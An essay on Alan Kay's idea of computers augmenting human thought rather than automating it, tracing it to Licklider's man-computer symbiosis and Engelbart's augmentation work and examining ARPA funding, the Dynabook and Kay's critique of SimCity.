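# Alan Kay on augmenting human thought instead of automating it: the inheritance from Licklider and Engelbart

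## What did Licklider and Engelbart propose, and how did Kay come to their ideas?

Alan Kay is an American computer scientist who helped to invent personal computing, the graphical user interface and object-oriented programming, and who won the 2003 Turing Award. He entered graduate school at the University of Utah in the autumn of 1966. The computing office of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-IPTO) funded the laboratory there and several others, though Kay had not yet heard of ARPA. Students in these laboratories visited one another's projects. At Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the engineer Douglas Engelbart was building NLS, the "oN-Line System", and his colleague Bill English would stop his own work to show it to junior visitors. Kay was still at Utah when Engelbart gave a public demonstration of NLS in December 1968. In the 1970s Kay worked at Xerox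 PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto where people from the ARPA laboratories built early personal computers, and English helped him to set up his group there. In *The Early History of Smalltalk*, Kay traces personal computing to the ARPA community's notions of "human-computer symbiosis", and to the recognition that they offered more than a better way to use a mainframe.

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and the first director of ARPA-IPTO, used the term man-computer symbiosis for a close partnership in which person and computer each do what they do best. He was director from 1962 to 1964, according to VPRI (2004), a memo from Kay's Viewpoints Research Institute. Engelbart's word was augmentation. Here, augmentation means using machines to increase what a person or group can understand and solve, with the people still doing the thinking, and automation means having a machine carry out a task,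 or a piece of thinking, in place of a person. Augmentation and automation overlap in practice. A program that plots a graph automates the plotting, and it may well augment the person who wanted to see the curve.

### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960) began *Man-Computer Symbiosis* by comparing people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Only one species of insect pollinates the tree, and its larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree to eat. The comparison overstates the dependence, since people could already think without computers, but it does show that the partners in Licklider's proposal are unlike each other and that neither is part of the other.

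Licklider needed that feature to distinguish symbiosis from what J.D. North, of the aircraft maker Boulton Paul, had called "mechanically extended man". In such a system, the operator supplies all the initiative and judgement, and the machine extends the operator's arm or eye. Automation had recently reversed this arrangement. Licklider observed that the people remaining in large computer-centred control systems mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He classed these systems as semi-automatic rather than symbiotic.

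Licklider was much more accommodating towards artificial intelligence. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar errors. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered its own. Rather than argue with the enthusiasts, he proposed "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and made his case for symbiosis in the interim. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. By Licklider's count, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might turn out to be ten, or five hundred, but he expected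 those years to be, for the intellect, "the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

So Licklider's case depends on timing and doesn't assume any limit on what machines can eventually do. Symbiosis would be worth a great deal if the interim turned out to be long, but would lose most of that value if it turned out to be short.

Licklider wanted the partnership to help people while they were still working out what the question was, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning along the way. Computers in 1960 solved problems that had already been formulated, using procedures laid down in advance, and an unforeseen alternative stopped the whole process. He also wanted the computer to keep up with events. He gave the example of someone trying to direct a battle with the computing service of the day, who would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer.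 The following week, the computer would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle would be over before it produced the result, a 20-foot sheet of paper suggesting a tactic worth simulating.

Licklider's evidence that this would improve thinking was a study of himself. He could find no time-and-motion analysis of technical thinking in the literature, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He cut the logging back when it threatened to become his main activity. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he had to compare six experiments relating the intelligibility of speech to the speech-to-noise ratio. Each experimenter had defined that ratio differently, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, and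 then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

If a machine did all the work in that 85 per cent and took none of the person's time, the person could do between six and seven times as much of the rest in the same hours. This is a rough upper limit, because the figure comes from a single subject who was also the observer and had a stake in the answer. Licklider admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and hoped that he was not typical. The preparation may also be hard to separate from the thinking, since someone who plots a graph by hand may learn about the data on the way. Licklider found that the relations became obvious only when the graph was finished, which suggests that he would have lost little in those cases by leaving the plotting to a machine. The same might not be true of a student who has yet to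 learn what a graph is good for.

Licklider's division of labour follows from the study. People would set the goals ("at least in the early years"), form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also recall roughly who had done relevant work and when, and handle the rare situations for which no program had a routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot and re-plot, and do the clerical work between decisions. It would also recognise patterns and make diagnoses where it usefully could, in a "clearly secondary" role. Licklider expected that in many operations the two contributions would blend too closely for anyone to separate them neatly.

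He then listed what stood in the way.

- **Speed and cost.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait on one person's thoughts, so many users would have to share it. He imagined "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years, combining a library with a shared computer, and a network joining them.
- **Memory.** Storing a technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. He expected to store references and quantitative results, and to leave the rest in books.
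- **Organisation of memory.** People recall things by name and by pattern, and a machine that searches its store item by item is too slow for them.
- **Displays and controls.** Nothing he knew of matched the convenience of a pencil and doodle pad. He wanted a surface on which person and computer could both draw, wall displays for teams, and perhaps speech, for which he thought a vocabulary of about 2,000 words would do.
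- **Language.** This he thought might be the most serious obstacle. We tell a computer which steps to take, whereas we tell a person what to achieve. Nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with every turn specified.

Licklider saw two ways around the problem of language. Programs might learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, or a person might combine ready-made routines by name. He thought the second approach was simpler and would be available sooner, and he complained that researchers neglected it. But he also wanted the first kind of program, which would ordinarily be called artificial intelligence, so his symbiosis would draw on the results of AI research.

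### Engelbart's system

Engelbart had permission to pursue his own research at SRI by 1959, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, and spent the next two years on a conceptual framework. The resulting report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), defines his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as his needs require, and to find solutions. By increased capability he meant understanding faster or better, gaining some useful understanding of situations that had been too complex before, and solving problems more quickly, more satisfactorily, or for the first time. He wanted to help diplomats, lawyers and biologists with their working problems, whether those last twenty minutes or twenty years, and was not interested in "isolated clever tricks".

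Engelbart opens with the example of an architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, specifies a floor slab and walls, looks at the result from the road above, and changes his mind. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. As he works, he builds a linked structure of lists and specifications that records the thinking behind the design. A colleague or the client can later explore and annotate this structure.

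Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system, of which the computer is only one component. Engelbart (1963) called it the H-LAM/T system in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, meaning a human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained. Language covers both the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them. Artifacts include pencils as well as computers. Methodology is how a person organises work on a problem, and training brings the skills up to a usable level. On this view, every educated person is already heavily augmented, and a designer who changes only the machine changes one part of a system whose parts depend on each other.

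Engelbart illustrated the dependence with an imaginary typewriter that retypes a passage from an old draft when the writer sweeps a stylus along it. This makes copying slightly faster. It also lets writers rearrange drafts easily, so they can write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards, which changes how they compose. More elaborate files then become practical to keep, and these make more complicated ways of working possible. Engelbart had at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification", but came to accept it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

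The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits the world view of the people who use it. Engelbart suspected that the physical means of handling symbols also affect both a culture's language and its capacity for intellectual work. He could not test better tools without building them, so he tested a worse one, a pencil tied to a brick. Writing "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting, and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing larger cut the time with the brick to 42 seconds but required a separate sheet of paper.

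Engelbart then imagined that the neatest writing tool people could make had always handled like that. Records would have been hard to keep, so commerce and government would have developed differently. Long calculations and careful written arguments would have been exhausting, and fewer people would have attempted them.

In Engelbart's timings, writing with a brick took about three times as long as writing without one. He did not report how many people wrote or how often, the writers had not practised with the brick, and nobody measured the effect on thinking. He claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for his hypothesis. His figures also show that handwriting takes nearly three times as long as typing, a comparison he did not pursue. If a factor of three is enough to stunt a civilisation, the typewriter should have transformed one, and it is hard to say that it did. His best answer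 is probably that his imaginary machine, unlike a typewriter, would also make it easy to move words around after writing them, and he expected that to change how people think.

### A group that improves its own means

Engelbart expected each improvement in computer aids to lead to further ones, whereas he thought most people who considered computers as aids pictured a single round of improvement. Better handling of symbols should give people better concepts, and better concepts should let them organise their work in more powerful ways, including the work of designing ways to handle symbols. He therefore recommended starting with computer programmers, and in particular with the researchers themselves. Four to six people would develop tools for the kind of programming "that you find you have to do in your research", and each tool that worked would speed up the development of the next.

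This also governed Engelbart's attitude to evidence. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but he came to think that real gains would be plain without delicate measurement, and that if nothing was obvious after about a year, it would be time to bring in more science. That is a reasonable rule for a small team in a hurry, but it gives outsiders little evidence to judge by. The most striking numbers in the 1962 report come from a character in a fictional demonstration, not from measurements. The character says that three augmented people working together seem more than three times as effective as one, and perhaps ten times as effective as three without the computer.

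By the end of 1968 the group had a working system. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes twelve display consoles sharing one computer, with ten normally kept in staff offices. Each had a keyboard, a five-key handset for one-handed commands, and a "mouse", which beat the light pen and the joystick for combined speed and accuracy in the group's own tests. Users kept plans, programs, reports and notes in one body of text, divided into numbered statements at different levels, with links between them. A skilled user could collapse a document to its top-level headings, or show only statements with particular content, and change the view several times in a few seconds. For meetings, six displays in the middle of a square table let twenty people look at the same page.

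The researchers were their own experimental subjects, and Engelbart and English acknowledged that the system would therefore reflect the tasks of a team that develops computer systems. They hoped that others could adopt all or part of it. Their evidence for its value was mostly their own experience with it. They reported, for instance, that readers disliked the numbered, indented text at first but fairly universally came to prefer it. Those readers had chosen to work there and had good reason to persist, so the finding is better evidence of what committed users can get used to than of what a lawyer or a biologist would gain.

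### Where the two programmes part

Engelbart credited Licklider with the most general clear case for using the modern computer in this way, and the two men agreed on much of the equipment. They disagreed, without saying so, about how much the user should have to change. Licklider mostly wanted to adapt the machine to the person. He took speech recognition seriously partly because a military commander could hardly leave his work to learn to type. Engelbart counted training among the means of augmentation and was willing to consider systems that required years of it. His system was meant to give individuals and groups new concepts and working habits, whereas Licklider's operator would get better results but remain much the same person.

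Licklider and Engelbart also differed on intelligent machines. Licklider expected his partnership between people and computers to last until machines could think on their own, and he said it might end then. Engelbart set no such limit on his. He argued that research could begin at once, without waiting for anyone to make computers more "intelligent", and that better machines could join the system as they arrived. He even let the computer take charge at times. In his fictional demonstration, it sits in "the executive seat" for a minute or so, asking the user questions in order to name and define a new concept. But his H-LAM/T system includes a human by definition, and he did not say what that human would contribute if the artifacts could solve the problem by themselves. Licklider had considered that case and conceded it to the machines.

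## How does Kay describe augmentation and AI under ARPA, and does the record agree?

Licklider was able to fund work on human-computer symbiosis in 1962, when he became the first director of ARPA-IPTO. Kay has described what followed many times, in speeches, emails and interviews, and usually presents it as a model of how to fund research. He knew the later 1960s firsthand, but he arrived at Utah two years after Licklider had left the office, so his account of its founding must come from other people.

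### Funding people instead of projects

In *The Power Of The Context*, his remarks on sharing the Draper Prize, an engineering award, Kay (2004) said that ARPA and later Xerox PARC had "visions rather than goals" and "funded people, not projects". The funders agreed on a desirable future but did not derive specific targets from it. They looked for very able people who "had to do, paid or not". Kay thought the usual oversight of such people was unnecessary and not really possible, and that even their peers could not easily review them. Rheingold (1985) had already quoted him as saying that ARPA funded people rather than projects and "didn't meddle for an extended period".

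In *Some excerpts from recent Alan Kay emails*, which went online in December 2017, Kay writes that the funders gave about 20 principal investigators the equivalent of several million dollars a year for five years to set up groups, often of eight or more people. The funders expected a "baseball percentage" of successes, around .350, or 35 per cent, which is an excellent batting average. In 2004 Kay had used the example of Ty Cobb, whose lifetime average he gave as .368. In an interview with Zuegel, *Alan Kay on the context and catalysts of personal computing*, he attributed the comparison to Licklider, who he said would be happy if 30 per cent of his people came through and regarded the rest as overhead instead of failure. The interview is undated, but Kay gives his age as 81, which puts it at about 2021.

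On these figures, about seven of the 20 groups would have to succeed. The reasoning is sound in that one very large success can make up for many failures, but Kay took the rate from baseball instead of listing the groups and counting how many succeeded. He also offers no comparison with programmes that set goals, which may also fail two times out of three. The rate is therefore better read as the amount of failure the funders were prepared to accept than as a result.

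Other accounts support Kay on the choice of people. Robert Taylor, who directed the office from 1966 to 1969, wrote the preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990), a volume in Licklider's honour. He recalled that Licklider's job included selecting researchers to build and lead groups, and that Licklider's annual budget for computer research was larger than those of all other government-supported agencies combined. Skinner's history of AI, *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012), describes the freedom ARPA gave researchers as its essential contribution to the field. Taylor admired Licklider and Skinner is openly enthusiastic about AI, so both are sympathetic sources, but they agree while writing about different parts of the programme.

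Kay wrote in 2017 that the funders had agreed on a vision and not on "goals or routes", but this needs more qualification, because Licklider imposed a route on Engelbart. Licklider cared a great deal about time-sharing, in which many users share one computer, and eight of the first nine organisations that the office funded in 1963 did work related to it. Engelbart had proposed an interactive workstation with its own local computer. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to a machine in Santa Monica, several hundred miles away, which was still being converted to time-sharing. Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive.

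### The sentence about amplifiers

Kay usually gives the vision as a single sentence, though the wording varies. His 2013 essay *Afterword* is about the Dynabook, his 1968 idea for a portable computer for children. In it, he quotes Licklider as saying that computers are destined to become "interactive intellectual amplifiers".

| Source | Kay's wording | Whose vision, according to Kay |
|---|---|---|
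| Kay, 2004 | "a complementary intellectual partner for people pervasively networked world-wide" | ARPA's and PARC's |
| Kay, 2013 | "interactive intellectual amplifiers for all people pervasively networked worldwide" | Licklider's, in the early 1960s |
| Kay, 2017 | "interactive intellectual amplifiers for all humans, pervasively networked world-wide" | Licklider's |
| Zuegel, about 2021 | "interactive intellectual amplifiers, for all humanity pervasively networked worldwide" | Licklider's standard answer when people asked what he was funding |

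The last three differ about as much as one would expect when someone repeats a sentence from memory. The change after 2004, from a partner to an amplifier, is larger.

The sentence appears neither in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* nor in *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which Licklider wrote with Taylor in 1968. The nearest phrase is "intelligence amplification", which they put in quotation marks near the end of the 1968 paper, where they warn that a network open only to a favoured few might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. Most of the sentence's ideas are in the two papers. Licklider imagined a network of thinking centres in 1960, and in 1968 he and Taylor asked whether being on line would be "a privilege or a right". Licklider may also have said the sentence aloud or written it elsewhere, but for now Kay is our source for it.

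The word "amplifiers" may be Kay's own. Engelbart discussed "intelligence amplification" in 1962, and in 1985 Rheingold used the phrase "mind amplifiers" when introducing Licklider. Rheingold also reported that Kay wanted to build a "fantasy amplifier" for schoolchildren.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from "mechanically extended man" because he wanted a second, dissimilar contributor. "Amplifier" is not quite the right word for his proposal, since an amplifier strengthens a signal that comes from somewhere else. Kay's 2004 phrase "complementary intellectual partner" is closer.

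### Who does the thinking

Kay's 2013 essay attributes another line to Licklider, a forecast that "humans will be able to think as no humans have thought before". Licklider wrote in 1960 that "the resulting partnership will think as no human brain has ever thought". Kay's version starts with "In a few years", which also resembles the 1968 paper. That paper opens with "In a few years, men will be able to" and predicts better communication through a machine than face to face. Kay probably combined the two lines from memory.

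The change affects who gains the new ability. Suppose an engineer and a program together find a bridge design that neither would have found alone. The engineer can check that the bridge will stand, but can't explain how they reached the design or produce another like it without the program. Licklider's sentence describes this case well, but it is much less clear that the engineer now thinks as no human has thought before.

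Licklider's sentence also allows the machine's share of the thinking to grow, which fits his expectation that machines might one day do nearly all of it. In Kay's version, a larger share for the machine counts as a gain only if the person's own thinking improves too. Engelbart, too, had attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, tools and methods. Taken at face value, Kay's wording puts more weight on the individual mind than either of the men he credits did, though he could reply that he meant only that people using computers are still people.

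### Whether Kay describes a split

Some histories of the period describe a split between augmentation and AI. In July 1990, in The Machine that Changed the World's *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), the interviewer remarked that Kay had divided the early visionaries into two groups, one of them interested in amplifying intelligence. This suggests that Kay had drawn such a line before, but here he replied that there had been a variety of conceptions, and that "some of those conceptions were had by the very same person".

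His example was John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy had suggested time-sharing and had also imagined networked utilities that would offer people all human knowledge. To search them, people would need an agent, software that pursues a goal on a person's behalf instead of being operated step by step. Later in the interview, Kay said that Taylor had set up the computing work at PARC to pursue man-computer symbiosis in all the directions that had interested ARPA, including AI and agents.

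Kay came nearest to describing a split in 2004, when he said that Engelbart and McCarthy had "extremely different ways of thinking of the ARPA dream". He was praising ARPA for being willing to fund "sometimes opposing points of view", and added that ideas from both men's projects are important parts of modern computing. In 2013 he listed AI among the technologies that Licklider's ideal and ARPA's money had produced, along with computer graphics, personal computing and the Internet. By about 2021, he was describing the ARPA community's purpose in Engelbart's terms, as raising the collective IQ of groups. Kay doesn't explicitly describe a split in any of these passages, and those from 1990 and 2013 count against one.

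Kay also owed a good deal to AI researchers. He traced his interest in children's education to a talk by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and then to a visit to the classrooms of Seymour Papert, who ran MIT's ARPA project on AI with Minsky. He said one of the deepest insights behind his object-oriented programming came from Lisp, the language McCarthy had designed for AI work. An idea from Lisp let Kay describe the core of his own language, Smalltalk, on a single sheet of paper, and his colleague Dan Ingalls implemented it in a month. As a postdoctoral researcher, Kay headed a committee on an AI supercomputer for ARPA's network, where he was supposed to guide senior people, including Minsky.

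### Two laboratories near Stanford

The journalist John Markoff sees a split between augmentation and AI. His *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024) describes two Pentagon-funded laboratories on either side of Stanford University in the 1960s. McCarthy founded the Stanford AI Laboratory to build a thinking machine, while Engelbart's group at SRI was trying to extend the human mind. In an earlier book, which List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End* quotes, Markoff called Engelbart's philosophy "in many ways the polar opposite" of AI.

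This seems right about the two men's ultimate aims. A program that proved theorems without help would have been a triumph for McCarthy, but by itself it would not have advanced Engelbart's aim of making people more capable. The daily work of the laboratories differed less. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, points out that AI researchers needed the largest and most expensive computers available and valued programs that ran. This gave them a strong interest in better languages and interactive systems. The column concludes that early AI contributed most to computing through this infrastructure, and much less by reproducing human thought. According to Skinner, the AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT also worked early on text editing, online news readers, computer music and drawing programs. Their researchers were building tools for themselves, much as Engelbart's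 group was.

AI and augmentation research were also less geographically separate than Markoff suggests. SRI had its own AI researchers, who were programming a robot called Shakey. In 1968, the year of Engelbart's public demonstration, they published a method for planning the robot's route that became standard.

ARPA funded both augmentation and AI. A study it commissioned in 1961, before Licklider arrived, had recommended research on communication between machines and their users, as well as on pattern perception, problem solving and learning. Engelbart also had money from elsewhere. The Air Force paid for his 1962 report, and Kay told Zuegel that Taylor had supported him from NASA. Taylor later used ARPA money for the 1968 demonstration. In 1990 Kay put its cost at about $175,000, and in the later interview he put it at about $900,000 "of today's money". The two figures do not quite match,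 since prices rose nearly eightfold between 1968 and 2021, but either is a large sum for a 90-minute presentation.

It is hard to say whether the office favoured augmentation or AI without knowing what share of its budget went to AI. Any figure would depend on how one classified projects such as MIT's Project MAC, which housed both time-sharing and Minsky's AI group. Both augmentation and AI suffered when Congress restricted military research funding around 1970. Kay blamed the restriction, known as the Mansfield Amendment, for ending ARPA's most adventurous work, and Skinner writes that doubts about defence funding after Vietnam tightened the money for AI.

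AI had a higher academic standing than augmentation. Taylor named Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford as the first four universities whose graduate programmes in computer science rested on ARPA research, and three of them were also the leading centres of AI. Four of the 11 people who won the Turing Award in its first decade were AI researchers, by the count in Communications of the ACM. Engelbart worked at a research institute that depended on contracts, and he had no university department to train his successors. Markoff writes that the mainstream thought his ideas "quaint and beside the point". This difference in standing may have done more than any decision at ARPA to separate the two fields.

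The people who ran the ARPA office do not seem to have regarded augmentation and AI as alternatives. Licklider had counted himself among the "enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" in 1960. In their 1968 paper, he and Taylor presented meetings held through a computer and software agents as parts of the same future. They praised one such meeting, held by Engelbart, at which the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. A few pages later they predicted that everyone would have an OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", which would take notes on what its owner read and bought, learn whom its owner respected, and handle minor matters on its own.

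So the split between augmentation and AI was mainly about aims, and it was sharpest between McCarthy and Engelbart. The money for both came from the same source, and the people were only partly divided, since McCarthy, Papert, Licklider and Kay all worked on both sides. Kay's description of one programme with room for opposing views fits this better than Markoff's description of two diverging paths, although Engelbart might have disputed how much room there was in 1963.

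## Why does Kay want computers to enlarge human thought, and does that rule out intelligent machines?

Kay praised ARPA for funding both augmentation and AI, but he had a preference of his own. His case for augmentation starts from a low opinion of how people think when nobody has trained them. He has made it in pieces, in essays and interviews from 1977 onwards. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

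1. Without training, people think poorly about anything far outside their daily experience.
2. Most human progress has come from inventions that make up for this, such as writing, printing and science.
3. These inventions work by changing the people who become fluent in them.
4. The computer can be an invention of this kind.
5. So we should judge a computer mainly by what its users become, and only secondarily by what it does for them.

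Kay told Zuegel that untrained thinking is mostly rationalising, and that this has not changed in 100,000 years. For example, we say both "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind", and quote whichever suits our mood. In a legend he likes, the lawgiver Solon had the Athenians write their principles on the walls of their buildings, where they soon noticed that the principles contradicted each other. Writing also lets a reader stop for five minutes to think about a sentence, which would annoy the other person in a conversation. The Athenians in the story used writing to get around a weakness in their thinking, without any change to their brains.

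The media theorist Marshall McLuhan gave Kay the idea that such inventions change their users. In *User Interface*, Kay (1989) explains McLuhan's view that people can receive a message only after they have absorbed the medium that carries it, much as a fluent reader stops noticing letters. McLuhan held that printing turned medieval Europe into a scientific society. For Kay, the main point was that the press did this by changing the thought patterns of those who learned to read, not just by making books plentiful. Kay had regarded the computer as a tool, or perhaps a vehicle, but he now called it a medium and expected that using it could change how a whole civilisation thought.

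This is the hardest part of the argument to check, because we can't know how Europe would have developed without the printing press. Kay found much of McLuhan "obscure and arguable", and his later versions of the argument are more cautious. He told Zuegel that the Renaissance was already starting and that printing sped it up. In his 1990 interview for The Machine that Changed the World, he said that books had never changed the thinking of a large part of the population, but that a critical mass of changed people had transformed civilisation for everyone else. These versions are easier to believe, but they support a more modest hope for computers, since if books left most people's thinking much as it was, computers might too.

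### Logo and the Dynabook

Kay saw what this might mean for children when he visited an early classroom trial of Logo, the programming language that Papert and his colleagues had designed for them, in 1967 or 1968 by his accounts. Children were writing programs that generated poetry or translated English into Pig Latin, and they were starting to steer a robot "turtle" that drew lines on the floor. Kay was impressed by the contrast with his own recent design, a desktop computer called the FLEX Machine, which had repelled the non-specialists who tried it. He later wrote that Logo went beyond augmenting the human intellect to the "early shaping of human intellect".

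Engelbart had also expected better tools to change how people think. But he worked with adults who already had problems to solve, and he was willing to train them for years. Kay admired the result but thought it neglected learners. In the 1990 interview he compared Engelbart's system, NLS, to a violin, because people could do wonderful things with it once they had memorised hundreds of commands. He and others had thought of the system as a car that would free people from the mainframe, which was like a railway with a fixed timetable. The car comparison suggested that learning to use a computer could wait until the last years of school, as driving lessons can, but it would be odd to make children wait that long for pencils.

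So Kay moved the aim from helping people with their problems to influencing what kind of thinkers they became before they met those problems. This is more ambitious than Engelbart's aim, and it is harder to test because the results take decades to appear.

On the flight back to Utah, Kay decided that children should not be tied to a desk. He drew a girl and a boy learning physics on portable machines, through a game they had programmed themselves. He then built a cardboard model of the machine, the Dynabook, which he could fill with lead pellets to try out different weights. Maxwell (2006), in *Tracing the Dynabook*, traces the personal computer to this educational vision and notes that Kay's group prototyped desktop computing for children before anyone thought of it as equipment for office workers.

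At Xerox PARC, Kay's group built larger machines as stand-ins for the Dynabook and invited about 250 children and 50 adults to try versions of Smalltalk over four years. In Scientific American's *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer* (1977), Kay described a 15-year-old's simulation of a helicopter flying over terrain taken from satellite maps. A professional artist spent months recreating his usual tools on the screen before discovering textures he could not have made with ink or paint. Kay concluded that non-experts would almost certainly have to do some programming for a personal computer to be of lasting help to them. He thought of this as literacy, which includes writing as well as reading.

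These visits are good evidence that children can program, but much weaker evidence that programming improves thinking. Kay's group wanted mainly to improve Smalltalk, and a helicopter simulation doesn't show whether its author reasoned better about anything else. By 2013 Kay himself had doubts. He wrote that he and his colleagues had relied naively on "automatic rationalism", the hope that people who learned about sciences and systems would become rational as a result. He now wanted to add training in thinking well under stress and despite desires that people hardly notice in themselves. This was a substantial concession, because it means fluency in a good medium is not enough by itself.

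### What was wrong with SimCity

In the computer game SimCity, the player runs a city. Crime appears on a map as the population grows. Paying for a police station reduces crime nearby, and giving the police more money reduces it further, as streets.mn's *thoughts on simcity* (2020) describes. Kay went to Maxis, the game's maker, to complain. He told Zuegel that he had found the game impressive but "anti-educational", because children could not see its rules, change them or add their own. He advised Maxis to ignore the educational awards it was getting.

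A child playing SimCity who sees crime fall after each new police station learns how the program works, but may assume that real cities work the same way. The game doesn't help the child tell the difference. Kay returned to this problem when the One Laptop per Child project, which made cheap computers for schoolchildren, planned to include SimCity. *Designing for Children* (2007) quotes him calling the game a black box of "soft somewhat arbitrary knowledge". He added that most anthropologists, sociologists, psychologists and economists would disagree violently with its rule about police. He was probably overstating this, since plenty of economists think that more police do reduce crime. But his objection would hold even if the rule were right, because a child who can't test it has to take it on trust.

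Suppose instead that the child could open the simulation's rule and make crime depend on unemployment. She could run two cities, one under each rule, see where they differ, and ask which looks more like her own town. She might still settle on a bad rule, but she would know that the rule was somebody's choice.

Will Wright, the game's designer, offers a reasonable defence in The Obscuritory's *When SimCity got serious*, saying that SimCity "was always meant to be a caricature" and not a realistic model. This answers anyone who wanted accurate forecasts from it, but it doesn't really answer Kay, since a caricature misleads people who can't tell what has been exaggerated. The laptop project partly addressed Kay's complaint. According to Slashdot, it planned to release the game's code, make the game scriptable, and eventually apply Papert's and Kay's ideas about education. Even then, a child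 who couldn't read the programming language would get little use from seeing the rules.

We can get four tests for software from this example and from what Kay says about literacy:

- Can users see the assumptions in the program?
- Can they change those assumptions and compare the results?
- Can they make things with it, as well as use what others have made?
- Do they do the important part of the thinking themselves?

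Kay wants more from a medium than creative freedom. In *Notes on the Dynabook*, Nielsen (2015) suggests calling a program a medium if one can imagine building a significant creative project with it, and he counts Microsoft Word as one. By Kay's standard, we would also have to ask whether years of using Word change how people think.

The last test takes the most judgement, because someone must decide which part of the thinking is important. In the 2007 text that *Designing for Children* quotes, Kay accepts black boxes at the side of the learning but not at its centre, and says that the centre shifts as the learner progresses. A calculator gets in the way of a child who is learning to divide, but five years later it may free the same child to work out an orbit. Kay also didn't want children to build everything from scratch. He thought the teacher should make sure the difficulties are worth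 overcoming, as in sport and music.

Kay had put this more simply in his 1977 article: "Do not automate the work you are engaged in, only the materials." He advised people who like to draw to program a new set of paints, and people who like music to make a new instrument instead of a player piano. So he accepts a good deal of automation, but objects when a machine takes over an activity that a person wanted to do or needed to learn.

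### Wisdom and power

Kay also cares about how people think because technology keeps making them more powerful. He asked Zuegel to imagine giving a cave dweller a spear with a million times the usual power. Unless training or culture also changes something in the cave dweller's brain, he said, the result is much worse than a million bad cave people with ordinary spears. He did not explain why, but presumably a million people with spears would get in each other's way. He thinks we are in this situation now and cope badly with it partly because our brains can hardly handle changes of scale. For example, we see two pictures a second as separate pictures, but twenty a second as a film.

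Kay wanted to make sure that wisdom exceeds power. In 2016 this became the mission of a new research group, the Human Advancement Research Community (HARC). Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, announced it as a project of YC Research and said that it had grown out of a conversation with Kay more than a year earlier (Altman, 2016, *HARC*). The group started with 20 researchers and support from the software companies Infosys and SAP. Kay sat on the advisory board and shared responsibility for its strategic vision, while others led the research.

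HARC's principal investigators argued that anyone's actions can now affect billions of others in ways that are hard to see. They concluded that everyone needs technology for building their own understanding of the world. They chose to start with programming languages, interfaces, education and virtual reality, and did not list AI.

It is hard to know what would count as success here, since wisdom and power can't be measured on the same scale. The goal is also in tension with Kay's view, written in 2013, that personal computing should let individuals do and think what only large organisations and the very rich could before. That would give more people more power. If he is right about untrained thinking, wider access to computers could make matters worse unless education keeps up, and education is slow. Kay prefers to reach children before they settle into a common-sense view of the world at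 around seven, and those children will not hold important positions for decades. Another way to try to keep wisdom ahead is to slow the growth of power, but HARC's mission was entirely about raising wisdom.

### Tools and agents

None of this rules out intelligent machines, and Kay worked towards them for much of the 1980s. Rheingold reported in 1985 that Kay was aiming for handheld, "artificially intelligent" toys for children by the tens of millions. Four years later, in the essay on user interfaces, Kay distinguished two ways people have extended themselves. *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, a recent commentary on the essay, summarises them as using tools directly and getting others to work towards our goals.

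Kay explained the distinction more fully in the 1990 interview. We manipulate a tool while watching it, but we manage an agent, which takes on our goals and watches us. Until then most agents had been people, though he would also count a sheepdog and perhaps a thermostat. He stressed that software agents could be useful without being as clever as people, and suggested "flexible competence" as a less loaded name for what they would need. He expected each of us to have ten or twenty of them because networks were growing, and nobody can point and click their way through a trillion objects scattered around the world.

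His example was an agent that searched news sources all night and assembled a newspaper for its owner to read at breakfast. Someone had built one about ten years earlier. It needed little intelligence, and succeeded mainly because it could work for hours while its owner slept. The front page might report fighting in Afghanistan, or that the owner's three o'clock meeting had been cancelled.

Kay also thought children could build AI. At a school in Los Angeles, his group was using a system called Playground to bring some AI techniques to children aged eight to ten. The children kept real animals, programmed simulated ones, and compared the two. Kay thought a strong imitation of human intelligence was still very far away, but he called it "a good goal", partly because pursuing it might show how people think.

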